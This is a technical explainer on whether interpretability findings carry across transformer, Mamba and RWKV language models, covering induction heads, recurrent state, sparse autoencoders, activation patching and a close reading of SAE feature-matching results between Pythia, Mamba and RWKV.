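# Universality of features and mechanisms across transformer, Mamba and RWKV language models

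## The question, the three architectures and the tools

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Most current language models are transformers, which are defined by attention, a mechanism that lets the model draw on every earlier token directly. Mamba and RWKV don't use attention. They keep a fixed-size memory, called the recurrent state, and update it at each token, so any information they use from far back in the text has to pass through that memory.

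Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine a network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it produces while processing text). Their results come overwhelmingly from transformers and are usually stated in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that responds to a recognisable property of the text, such as being inside a quotation. A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. If researchers find a feature or circuit in a transformer, should they expect to find it in a model without attention?

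### The universality hypothesis

The expectation that findings carry over is called the universality hypothesis. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Zoom In* as the last of three claims about neural networks. The first two are that features are the basic units of a network and that weights connect features into circuits. The third is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

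All three claims were deliberately speculative, and there was little evidence for universality. Olah and colleagues studied vision models, not language models. They had found a couple of simple features, such as curve detectors, in AlexNet, InceptionV1 and residual networks, and in models trained on a different set of images. They called this evidence anecdotal and described what stronger evidence would require. To show that a feature is universal, researchers would need to find the same feature in many models, not merely a correlated one. For example, a fur detector and a dog-body detector are different features, though they respond to many of the same images.Key evidence for universal circuits would be matching features across several layers, connected by the same weight structure in each model.

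Nobody can run that last test as written between a transformer and Mamba, because the transformer's attention weights have no counterpart in Mamba. Models can agree at three levels. Two models share features if each has a direction for the same property of the text, even if the directions have different coordinates. They share an algorithm if they go through the same steps from input to output. They share components if the same kind of part does each step. Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at the others. For example, two models could both have a feature for "this word has occurred before" but compute it through different steps. Because the architectures here have different parts, they can share components only in the sense that different parts play matching roles.

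Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish weak from strong universality a little differently. Weak universality means that models converge on algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, even where they encode them differently. Strong universality adds the claim that the internal representations themselves approach a common form. They consider the weak version supported by features, attention patterns and circuits that recur across models. The strong version has less support because the evidence for it relies on similarity metrics whose results recent studies found fragile.

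How researchers should proceed depends largely on whether universality holds. Olah and colleagues wrote that if it held in the strongest sense, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in every new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer between models and others do not. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), who compared a transformer with Mamba in *Towards Universality*, expected universality across architectures to be such a case.

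Barez and colleagues still list transfer beyond transformers among the open problems of 2026. Researchers developed the standard methods for feature extraction, model editing and circuit discovery around the parts of a transformer. It is still unclear how the recurrent state in Mamba and RWKV stores information, and how to trace a cause through successive updates of that state. Hybrid models combine attention layers with recurrent layers, so tools that work only on attention would leave the recurrent layers unexamined. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) excluded an early hybrid, Striped Hyena 7B, from its study of recurrent models because that model contains attention blocks.

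### What the architectures have in common

All three architectures learn by predicting the next token, and all three have a residual stream. This is a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. If $h_{\ell}$ stands for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $F_{\ell}$ for whatever that layer computes, then

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + F_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The stream starts as a representation of the token and ends as the sum of that representation and everything the layers add. A final matrix turns the last vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the logits give the probabilities of the next token. Because the layers only add to the stream, researchers can study it the same way in any of these models, by examining what it contains at a given depth and seeing what changes when they alter it there.

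The architectures differ inside $F_{\ell}$, in how they move information from one position to another. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where "sat" is a natural next word. If each word and the full stop count as one token, the first "cat" is at position 2, "sat" is at position 3, and the second "cat" is at position 9, where the model predicts the next token. To predict "sat" from the text itself, the model needs information from position 3 at position 9.

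### Attention and the induction head

A transformer layer has an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately, by way of a wide row of neurons. The attention module moves information between positions, and it consists of several heads working in parallel. At each position a head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from the residual stream. Its output at position $t$ is a weighted average of the values up to that point:

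$$\text{out}_t=\sum_{i\le t} a_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad a_{t,i}=\frac{e^{\,q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{j\le t}e^{\,q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query vector. The weight $a_{t,i}$ is large where the query at $t$ matches the key at $i$. Suppose the exponent at position 9 is 4 for "sat" and 0 for the other eight tokens. Then "sat" receives a weight of $e^4/(e^4+8)$, about 0.87, and the head's output is mostly the value of "sat". A second matrix projects that output back into the residual stream.

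A single head that attends to tokens similar to the current one will attend from the second "cat" to the first, at position 2, which is one token too early. Olsson and colleagues describe a circuit of two heads in different layers that attends to "sat" instead. The first, a previous-token head, copies information about each token into the next position, so position 3 holds both "sat" and the fact that "cat" came before it. The second, called the induction head, is in a later layer and attends to positions whose preceding token equals the current one. At the second "cat", its query matches the key at position 3, and the head raises the probability of "sat". One-layer transformers have no induction heads, because the circuit needs one head to use the output of another.

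The rule is general: after a sequence [A][B] ... [A], predict [B], whatever A and B are. To identify induction heads in models too large for a full analysis of the weights, Olsson and colleagues define them by behaviour, on sequences of random tokens that repeat. A head qualifies if it does two things:

- *Prefix matching.* The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
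- *Copying.* The output of the head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Random tokens matter here, because knowledge of English cannot help with them. A head that merely attends to plausible next words would fail.

Olsson and colleagues also made the larger claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers. They define in-context learning as predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measure it by comparing the prediction error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training and removed individual heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed in the same short stretch of early training in which in-context learning rose sharply, and removing these heads from small models greatly reduced it. They call the evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but it is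 mostly correlational for large models with MLPs. The mechanism is therefore much better established than its share of in-context learning in large transformers.

The definition of an induction head refers to attention, so no model without attention can have one. Looking for the same circuit in Mamba requires defining it by what it does, which takes two steps. Association binds a key to its value, here "cat" to "sat", and retrieval fetches the value when the key returns. In the transformer, the previous-token head performs association and the induction head performs retrieval. Induction, in the wider sense that applies to every architecture, means continuing [A][B] ... [A] with [B] by association followed by retrieval, although studies differ on how strictly they apply this definition.

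### Mamba

Attention in a transformer compares every token in a text with every other, so the computation for $T$ tokens grows with $T^2$. The model must also store the keys and values of every token it has processed. Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023) report in *RWKV* that their recurrent architecture needs computation that grows only with $T$ and memory that does not depend on $T$. Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in the same year, achieves similar reductions by a different method.

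A Mamba layer has two routes between positions. The first is a short convolution, a fixed mixing of each token with the few before it, four positions in all by default. The second is the recurrent state. With $x_t$ for the layer's input at position $t$ after a linear projection, and leaving out some details, the description in Wang and colleagues comes to

$$c_t=\text{SiLU}\big(\text{Conv}(x_t,x_{t-1},x_{t-2},x_{t-3})\big),\qquad h_t=F_a(c_t)\circ h_{t-1}+F_b(c_t).$$

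SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function, $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, and $h_t$ is now the recurrent state, not the residual stream. The factor $F_a$ determines how much of the old state is kept, and $F_b$ is what the layer adds to it. Both depend on $c_t$, and therefore on the current token and its neighbours. Paulo and colleagues describe this dependence on the input as Mamba's main innovation, since it lets the model retain more after some tokens than after others.

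In the example, the convolution at position 3 covers "The cat sat", so what the layer writes into its state there can already contain the pair "cat, sat", which can be used for association. At position 9 the convolution covers only "mat", the full stop, "The" and "cat", so information about "sat" has to come through the state. How much of that information remains depends on the tokens in between. If $F_a$ for one entry of the state is 0.9 at each of the positions 4 to 9, then $0.9^6$, or 53%, of what the layer wrote there at position 3 remains at position 9. If the full stop produced a factor of 0.1 instead, only 6% would remain.

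The layer then reads its state by multiplying it with a vector computed from $c_t$, so the second "cat" can influence which part of the memory comes out, roughly as a query influences attention. But a transformer at position 9 can draw on nine separate values, while the Mamba layer has merged all nine tokens into a single state of fixed size.

The layer multiplies the result by a gate, another vector computed from the input at that position, and then adds the product to the residual stream. A single block therefore handles both mixing between positions and processing within each position. There is no separate MLP, and Wang and colleagues note that MLP neurons have hardly any counterpart in Mamba. The layers also do not correspond one to one, since the Mamba model in their comparison has 24 and the transformer of similar size has 12.

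### RWKV

Researchers have studied RWKV's internals far less than Mamba's, although trained RWKV models with 169 million to 14 billion parameters have existed since 2023. Each RWKV layer has a time-mixing block, which carries information across positions, and a channel-mixing block.

The short-range route is the token shift. Wherever a transformer would compute a key from the current vector, RWKV first blends that vector with the one before it:

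$$k_t=W_k\big(\mu_k\circ x_t+(1-\mu_k)\circ x_{t-1}\big)$$

The vector $\mu_k$ sets the proportions for each channel (each entry of the vector). RWKV computes the value $v_t$ and a third vector, the receptance $r_t$, in the same way, but with their own proportions. At position 3, the key and value can therefore contain a mixture of "cat" and "sat". This mixing reaches back one token, compared with three for Mamba's convolution.

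For the long range, Peng and colleagues use a weighted average in which older tokens count for less:

$$wkv_t=\frac{A_{t-1}+e^{u+k_t}\circ v_t}{B_{t-1}+e^{u+k_t}},\qquad A_t=e^{-w}\circ A_{t-1}+e^{k_t}\circ v_t,\qquad B_t=e^{-w}\circ B_{t-1}+e^{k_t}$$

Each channel has its own decay rate $w$, and $u$ is a separate adjustment for the current token. $A$ is a running sum of the values, each weighted by its key, and $B$ is the running sum of the weights alone. At each token the model multiplies both sums by $e^{-w}$ and adds the newest term, so it does not need to store the text. These two sums are the recurrent state in RWKV version 4, while version 5 has a matrix-shaped state.

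At position 9, the word "sat" enters the sum with the factor $e^{-5w+k_3}$. Its weight has decayed to 61% of its original value in a channel with $w=0.1$, and to less than 1% in a channel with $w=1$. Channels with a small $w$ can therefore retain "sat" for a long time, while those with a large $w$ retain only recent words.

The formula resembles attention but contains no query. The weight of "sat" relative to the other earlier tokens depends on their keys and distances, so the second "cat" cannot change it. The current token adds its own term to the average, but within a channel that term dilutes all earlier tokens in the same proportion. The current token also scales the channels of the finished average through a gate computed from the receptance $r_t$. If RWKV continues the text with "sat" because "cat" has appeared again, this block cannot have done it by selecting position 3, as an attention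 head would. The intervening words also cannot change the rate of decay, as they can in Mamba, because $w$ is the same for every token after training.

The channel-mixing block does have neurons. According to Paulo and colleagues, it plays a similar role to a transformer's MLP, but its input also passes through a token shift, so even these neurons receive a blend of two positions.

### Sparse autoencoders

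The three architectures have few components in common that can be compared directly. A transformer computes attention weights explicitly, such as 0.87 from position 9 to position 3. Mamba and RWKV don't compute a table of such weights, though one can often work out an equivalent. The 53% in the Mamba example is an implied weight of this sort, and Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Ali and others that Mamba attends to earlier tokens implicitly, through the matrices it uses to handle its state. Neurons are also hard to compare. Mamba has no MLP neurons, and single neurons are often poor units of analysis even within one model. Olah and colleagues found one in a vision network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons by giving each feature its own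 direction, spread across many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to recover those directions. Researchers train it on activations from one place in a model, for instance the residual stream after a given layer. It has one hidden layer, much wider than the activation vector $x$. The encoder computes a strength for each item $i$ of a large learned dictionary, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of the items it has found:

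$$f_i(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(w_i^{\text{enc}}\cdot x+b_i\big),\qquad \hat{x}=\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i^{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so that an item is either absent or present to some positive degree. Training minimises the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the strengths:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of items at once, and none would need to mean anything. With it, each item used adds to the loss, so the reconstruction with the lowest loss uses few. Suppose an item's direction has length 1 and its true strength is $a$. The best choice of $f$ then minimises $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$, which gives $f=a-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=1$, a strength of 3 becomes 2.5 and a strength of 0.4 becomes 0. The penalty removes faint items, as intended, but it also understates strong ones,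 an effect known as shrinkage. Some later designs avoid this, such as top-k SAEs, which drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths.

Researchers interpret an item by collecting the passages on which it is strongest and looking for what they have in common. The procedure does not rely on attention, neurons or a recurrent state, so Wang and colleagues could train SAEs of the same design, with 24,576 items for vectors of 768 numbers, on both a transformer and Mamba.

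An SAE is itself a model of the network, and Barez and colleagues warn that such a model may contain features the network lacks and miss features the network has. Chance also affects the comparison. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points need not learn the same dictionary, and two transformers that differ only in their random seed will not have identical activations. If some transformer features have no match in Mamba, the cause may therefore be the architecture or chance. A seed control repeats the comparison between two runs that differ only in the seed, which shows the most agreement one could expect between architectures.

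### Activation patching

An SAE shows what a direction responds to, but not whether the model uses that direction, which is what claims about circuits depend on. Activation patching tests this by replacing an internal activation with one from another run and checking whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues describe a version for locating stored facts. The researcher runs the model once on the intact prompt and once with enough noise added to the prompt to destroy the correct answer. The researcher then repeats the noisy run many times, each time restoring one activation from the intact run in a different place, and notes where this brings back the correct answer.

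A second text can replace the noise. For example, the first text could be "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and the second could have "lay" instead of "sat". At position 9, the logit of "sat" minus the logit of "lay" might be +4 for the first text and −4 for the second. The experimenter then runs the model on the second text again, but overwrites the residual stream at one position, after one layer, with its value from the first text. If the difference rises from −4 to +2, the patch has recovered six of the eight points, or 75%, and the activation at that position and layer carries much of the information that distinguishes "sat" from "lay".

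Repeating the procedure over all layers and positions traces the path of the information through the model. Before the first layer, a patch at position 3 must recover everything, because the two texts differ only there. After the last layer, it can recover nothing, because the model takes its prediction from position 9. The information moves from position 3 to position 9 between these layers, and the components that write to position 9 at the depth where this happens are the candidates for retrieval. Two refinements are common in the literature. Path patching replaces an activation along only one connection, for instance only in the input to one later component. Interchange interventions swap in a value from another input to test a specific hypothesis about what the activation encodes.

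Residual-stream patching works the same way in all three architectures, but patching inside the layers differs. A transformer layer keeps a separate key and value for every position, so in "The cat sat on the mat" a researcher can replace those for "sat" and leave the rest unchanged. A Mamba or RWKV layer merges information from the tokens into a state. Overwriting that state after position 6 replaces everything the layer has retained from the sentence. To isolate the contribution of a single word, a researcher has to use another method, such as patching what the layer writes at position 3 before it enters the state.

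## Matching sparse autoencoder features between Pythia, Mamba and RWKV

If two models share a feature, it should be active on the same tokens when both models process the same text. Researchers can therefore look for shared features without comparing weights, by running both models on a long text, recording the strength of every feature at every token, and searching for pairs whose strengths rise and fall together. Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) did this for a transformer and Mamba, then repeated it with RWKV.

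### Universal neurons, the precedent

The method comes from research on single neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied how many neurons in one copy of the transformer GPT-2 had a counterpart in four other copies that differed only in their random seed. They ran all five copies on 100 million tokens and computed the Pearson correlation between every neuron in the first copy and every neuron in each of the others. This correlation is 1 if two neurons rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. For each neuron, Gurnee and colleagues kept the highest correlation.

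The highest of many thousands of correlations will be well above zero even by chance, so they needed a baseline. They multiplied the activations of each layer in the other copies by a random matrix. This roughly rotates the layer, so most of its information remains but no longer lines up with single neurons. For each neuron, they took the best correlation with real neurons, subtracted the best correlation with a rotated layer, and averaged the difference over the copies. They counted the neuron as universal if this average was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge has no principled basis.

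Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27%) passed in GPT2-medium, compared with 4.16% in GPT2-small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, the transformer that Wang and colleagues later used. The neurons that passed usually had a clear interpretation. One is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, and another is active in medical text. The neurons that passed also tended to have counterparts at a similar depth in the other copies.

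Gurnee and colleagues changed the random seed but deliberately kept the architecture and training data fixed. A new seed is the smallest change one can make, so the similarity they found should be a rough upper bound on the similarity that would remain after a larger change, such as a different architecture. For neurons, that bound is very low. Comparing a transformer with Mamba therefore required a different unit, and Mamba has no MLP neurons in any case.

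### How the matching works

Wang and colleagues used SAE features as that unit. From here on, "feature" means an item in an SAE's dictionary. They compared Pythia-160M (12 layers) with Mamba-130M (24 layers). The numbers in the names are parameter counts in millions. Pythia is larger mainly because it uses separate matrices for reading tokens in and for scoring the next token, which adds about 30 million parameters.

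The two models have the same tokenizer, so their activations on a text can be compared token by token. Both were trained on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. These conditions make shared features easier to find, and the results do not show how well features would match between models trained on different data.

The researchers trained a separate SAE on the residual stream after every layer. Each SAE has 24,576 features, for a total of 294,912 in Pythia and 589,824 in Mamba. They then ran both models on 1 million tokens from SlimPajama, another text collection, and recorded how strongly each feature activated at each token.

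Their measure is the maximum pairwise Pearson correlation, or MPPC. For feature $i$ in Pythia it is

$$\rho_i^{p\to m}=\max_j\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(v_i^p-\mu_i^p)(v_j^m-\mu_j^m)\big]}{\sigma_i^p\,\sigma_j^m}.$$

Here $v_i^p$ lists the strength of the Pythia feature on each of the million tokens, and $v_j^m$ is the same list for feature $j$ in Mamba. $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each list. The maximum is over all features in all 24 Mamba SAEs, so a feature from any layer of Pythia can match one from any layer of Mamba.

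To illustrate the measure, suppose a Pythia feature responds to "cat" and Mamba has only three features. The text is "The cat saw the dog. The cat", which has eight tokens.

| Feature | The | cat | saw | the | dog | . | The | cat | Correlation with the Pythia feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, "cat" | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | |
| Mamba A, "cat" | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.96 |
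| Mamba B, animals | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.41 |
| Mamba C, "The" | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −0.33 |

Each row has a mean of 1, so the Pythia feature deviates from its mean by 3 on each "cat" and by −1 on the other six tokens. The squares of these deviations add up to 24. Feature A deviates by 2 and 4 on the two occurrences of "cat" and by −1 elsewhere, and its squares add up to 26. The products of the two features' deviations on each token add up to $3\cdot2+3\cdot4+6=24$, so the correlation is $24/\sqrt{24\cdot26}$, or 0.96. Feature B gives $8/\sqrt{24\cdot16}$, or 0.41, because it is also active on "dog". The MPPC of the Pythia feature is the highest of the three correlations, 0.96. If feature A were ten times as strong on every token, the result would be the same, since the correlation does not depend on scale.

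MPPC can match any number of Pythia features to the same Mamba feature. If Pythia had a "cat" feature in each of five layers, all five could match one Mamba feature. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains feature dictionaries for several language models, notes that this best-match correlation is an upper bound on what any one-to-one pairing between two separately trained dictionaries could achieve. It also counts only features that are active at least ten times. This guards against chance matches, because two features that are each active only on the same single token out of a million would correlate perfectly. Wang and colleagues do not mention such a threshold.

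*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used a stricter procedure to compare transformers with other transformers, such as Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M. It removed features that do not stand for a concept and cases where several features had the same match. The averages in Wang and colleagues include both, so they measure how well the Mamba dictionaries cover Pythia's features, not the number of distinct pairs.

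### Baselines and seed controls

An average MPPC is hard to interpret without a baseline. For a lower limit, Wang and colleagues matched Pythia's features against a random SAE with as many features as Mamba's, keeping only the strongest features at each token so that the sparsity was also the same. They repeated this 16 times and estimated that chance would produce an average above 0.196 less than 1% of the time.

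For an upper limit, Wang and colleagues ran two seed controls, one for the randomness in training a language model and one for the randomness in training SAEs:

- *Another Pythia.* They matched Pythia's features against those of a Pythia trained with another seed, which changes both the initial weights and the order of the training data.
- *Retrained SAEs.* They trained another set of SAEs on the same Pythia and matched the two sets. Here the language model is identical, and only the SAE training differs.

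The average MPPC was 0.681 between Pythia and Mamba, 0.725 between the two Pythia models, and 0.806 between the two sets of SAEs on the same Pythia model. More than 25% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95.

Perfect agreement would give 1. Retraining the SAEs lowers the average by 0.194, retraining Pythia lowers it by a further 0.081, and switching to Mamba lowers it by another 0.044. The drops for any single feature need not add up this way. Still, well over half of the average shortfall between Pythia and Mamba also appears when only the SAEs are retrained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, likewise found that the features an SAE learns depend heavily on its random seed.

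Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with other texts, other SAE settings and larger models. The last column below is the average for the other Pythia minus the average for Mamba.

| Setting | Mamba | Another Pythia | Retrained SAEs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (SlimPajama) | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 | 0.044 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 | 0.037 |
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
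| Half the sparsity penalty | 0.673 | 0.717 | 0.800 | 0.044 |
| Double the sparsity penalty | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.833 | 0.046 |
| Twice as many SAE features | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 | 0.032 |
| Top-k SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 | 0.037 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 | 0.055 |

The average MPPC varies by more than a tenth between settings, so no single value expresses how similar Pythia and Mamba are. Mamba's average is always below the other Pythia's, and this gap is much steadier, between 0.02 and 0.055. The gap is smallest on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The first preprint, from October 2024, used OpenWebText for its main results, so the match looks slightly closer in its headline figures of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.81 than in those of the conference version.

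All three averages are higher at 2.8 billion parameters, so the agreement is not limited to very small models of 130 to 160 million. The gap is also the largest in the table, but the other Pythia in this comparison is Pythia-2.8B-v0, an earlier release of the same model that may differ in more than the seed. Even 2.8 billion parameters is modest for a language model, and the experiments do not show whether the gap would keep growing in larger ones.

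### Whether Mamba's extra layers inflate its score

The comparison with another Pythia is biased in Mamba's favour. A Pythia feature has 589,824 candidates to match in Mamba but only 294,912 in the other Pythia, because Mamba has twice as many layers. Adding candidates can raise a maximum but never lower it, so some of Mamba's 0.681 may come from the larger pool.

The row with twice as many SAE features helps estimate the size of this effect. Doubling every dictionary raised the average for Mamba by 0.020 and the average for the other Pythia by 0.008. If doubling the number of layers has a similar effect, a comparison with equal pools would widen the gap from 0.044 to between 0.05 and 0.065. This estimate is rough, since larger dictionaries also change which features there are to match. The true effect could well be smaller, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. SAEs on neighbouring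 layers therefore probably learn many of the same features, and the additional layers would contribute few new candidates. Matching Pythia against every second layer of Mamba would settle the question and take little extra work.

Even the wider gap would be small compared with the 0.194 drop from retraining the SAEs. The larger pool makes Mamba look somewhat more similar to Pythia than it is, but it cannot explain most of the agreement, because random SAEs with the same number of features average below 0.2.

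### The difference for each feature

Averages can hide a group of features that exist in only one architecture. If 5% of Pythia's features had no counterpart in Mamba and the rest matched as well as ever, the average would fall only a little. Wang and colleagues therefore also computed a difference for each feature,

$$\Delta_i=\rho_i^{p\to m}-\rho_i^{p\to p'},$$

where $p'$ is the Pythia with another seed. A feature might reach only 0.5 in Mamba, which looks like a poor match. If it also reaches only 0.5 in the other Pythia, $\Delta_i$ is zero, and the architecture is not to blame. A feature that reaches 0.9 in the other Pythia and 0.2 in Mamba has a difference of −0.7, and it would be a good candidate for something that transformers learn and Mamba does not.

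The difference lay between −0.23 and 0.07 for 90% of Pythia's features, and within 0.05 of zero for more than 60%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the features in the second group are consistently present after the change of architecture, but this is too strong for some of them. A feature that reaches only 0.15 in both Mamba and the other Pythia has a difference of zero, but no convincing match in either model. The 60% therefore includes some features that depend on the particular run or SAE.

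The other 10% amounts to about 29,500 features. Any features specific to transformers should be among those with a large negative difference. Wang and colleagues report that they could not identify any architecture-specific features. However, their measure cannot reliably distinguish a missing feature from a shared one with an abstract meaning, so some may still exist.

### Neurons across architectures

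Wang and colleagues also computed the correlations for neurons, to check whether they needed SAEs. They matched Pythia's MLP neurons with Mamba's activations after the SiLU function, the nearest equivalent in Mamba. The average correlation was 0.291, against 0.078 for a random baseline. Fewer than 15% of the neurons had a match above 0.4, while more than 55% of the SAE features had one above 0.7.

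The neurons therefore match better than chance, but few have a clear counterpart. Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to compare features instead. Gurnee and colleagues found similarly few universal neurons between Pythia models that differed only in their seed, so the scarcity of matches is not evidence that the architectures differ. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also supports comparing features. It measured how much an input's nearest neighbours overlap between two models, and found that they typically overlap more with sparse features than with the original activations.

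### Matches at proportional depth

Most matching features are at about the same relative depth in both models. A feature from layer $l$ of Pythia's 12 layers most often has its match around layer $2l$ of Mamba's 24. For example, a feature for the phrase "more or less" is in layer 6 of Pythia, and its match is in layer 12 of Mamba. The pattern doesn't hold for Pythia's last layer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the residual stream there is so different that the SAE works less well.

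Gurnee and colleagues had seen the same tendency for neurons in models with the same layer design. The tendency is more informative between Pythia and Mamba because a Mamba block works so differently from a transformer layer. It suggests that features appear in a similar order and at a similar relative depth in both models. It does not show that the same computation produces them, since MPPC uses only the residual stream after each layer.

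Wang and colleagues also ran the comparison in reverse, looking for the best Pythia match for each Mamba feature. MPPC is not symmetric, and the average rose from 0.68 to 0.74 even though there were half as many candidates. Between the two Pythia models, the direction made little difference (0.72 and 0.71).

Their explanation is that a larger share of Mamba's features is simple, and simple features match better. Mamba's first five layers mostly match Pythia's first two, especially the first. Its first seven match Pythia's first three, though this is only slightly fewer than proportional depth would predict. Simple features therefore seem to take up somewhat more of Mamba's depth than of Pythia's. However, the 0.74 has no proper control, which would be a second Mamba with another seed. The 0.71 between Pythia models is not a substitute, because Pythia's features are different and apparently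 more complex.

### Why the best matches are simple features

Wang and colleagues inspected matched pairs and found that those with a correlation close to 1 were typically active on a single token, such as a particular word, prefix, digit or punctuation mark. Pairs with correlations between about 0.3 and 0.8 tended to be more complex. In one pair with a correlation of 0.68, the Pythia feature was active on "in" when it marked a place, and the Mamba feature when it marked a time or place. In another, with a correlation of 0.36, the Pythia feature was active on intellectual works or parts of them, and the Mamba feature on words related to books, videos and events.

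Complexity lowers the correlation between two features even if they have the same meaning. In the toy text, suppose both models have a feature for animals. The Pythia feature has a strength of 1 on each "cat" and 6 on "dog", while the Mamba feature has 3 on each "cat" and 2 on "dog". Both are active on every animal and on nothing else, but their correlation is only $10/\sqrt{30\cdot14}$, or 0.49, because they respond most strongly to different animals. Features for a single token can differ less in this way.

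This is why the researchers could not find features specific to one architecture. A low correlation may mean that Mamba lacks the feature, or that it has the feature but with different activation strengths across the examples. They warn that the same problem affects crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on two models at once to find where they differ. To address the problem, they use the difference $\Delta_i$. A complex feature should lose about as much correlation in the other Pythia as in Mamba, so subtracting one correlation from the other should cancel most of the effect.

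To test the pattern on more features, they had the language model GPT-4o score them. For each feature, GPT-4o received ten passages on which the feature was strongest, each 17 tokens long, with the strength at every token. The instructions asked for a complexity score on this scale:

1. A single token, such as an opening bracket.
2. A single word in several spellings or languages.
3. A phrase, a category or a sentence structure, such as website addresses.
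4. A high-level structure, such as return statements in code.
5. A theme that unites diverse contexts, such as feelings of togetherness.

Wang and colleagues report results for scores from 1 to 4. Simpler features had higher MPPC, both with Mamba and with the other Pythia. The relation was weaker between two sets of SAEs on the same Pythia, where features with a score of 1 matched slightly worse on average than those with a score of 2. In the histograms by layer, MPPC falls steadily from Pythia's early layers to its late ones, which is consistent with the general trend because later features tend to be more complex.

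GPT-4o also scored how well the ten passages fit a single pattern. Features with an MPPC below about 0.2 mostly scored low. The researchers examined many of these by hand and found features that were active on unrelated text with no discernible pattern. They guess that such features come from noise in training the SAE or the model. If that is right, many of the worst matches do not reflect differences between Pythia and Mamba.

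The automatic scores are weak evidence. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with those of human experts, who rated 64 features for complexity and 32 for consistency. GPT-4o's scores accounted for 29% of the variation in the human ratings of complexity and 17% for consistency. Agreement this low can support a broad trend at most, although Wang and colleagues describe the comparison as validating the automatic scores. More generally, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that metrics of this kind can fail to distinguish a trained model from one with random weights.

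Because simpler features tend to have higher correlations, the 25% of features with a match above 0.95 probably include many that are active on one particular token. Such a feature can be present before the first layer, because the residual stream starts as a representation of the current token. With a shared tokenizer, it will be active at exactly the same positions in both Pythia and Mamba. Researchers can learn little from such a match about what the two models have learned to compute.

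None of the controls measures how much of the agreement arises in this way. The random SAE has the right number of features and sparsity, but its features do not respond to tokens. A better baseline would be a Mamba with untrained weights, because its residual stream still contains the identity of each token. The middle of the distribution is more informative for the same reason. A pair at 0.6 for a complex theme, with an equally good match in the other Pythia, is better evidence of a shared learned feature than a pair at 0.99 for a bracket.

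### The repetition with RWKV

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with RWKV-4-169M, trained on the Pile. They matched features in both directions between all three models.

| Features of | Best match in Pythia | Best match in Mamba | Best match in RWKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.72 (another seed) | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.74 | – | 0.71 |
| RWKV | 0.49 | 0.55 | – |

All of these averages are far above the 0.196 that Wang and colleagues estimated for chance in the comparison with Mamba, so RWKV shares many features with both of the other models. Features of Pythia and Mamba have fairly good matches in RWKV, but RWKV's features have much poorer matches in Pythia and Mamba. The results are therefore less uniform than Wang and colleagues suggest in the conference version, where they describe the correlation patterns as consistent across the three architectures.

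There are at least two explanations. RWKV may have learned features that the other two models lack, or its SAEs may have learned more noisy features. Noisy features would have no match anywhere, so they would lower the bottom row without much effect on the RWKV column. Distinguishing between these explanations would take a second RWKV trained with another seed, or a second set of SAEs on the same RWKV, and the study reports neither. If the features of two RWKVs matched at only 0.55, the architecture would hardly matter, while a match of 0.75 would leave a real difference to explain.

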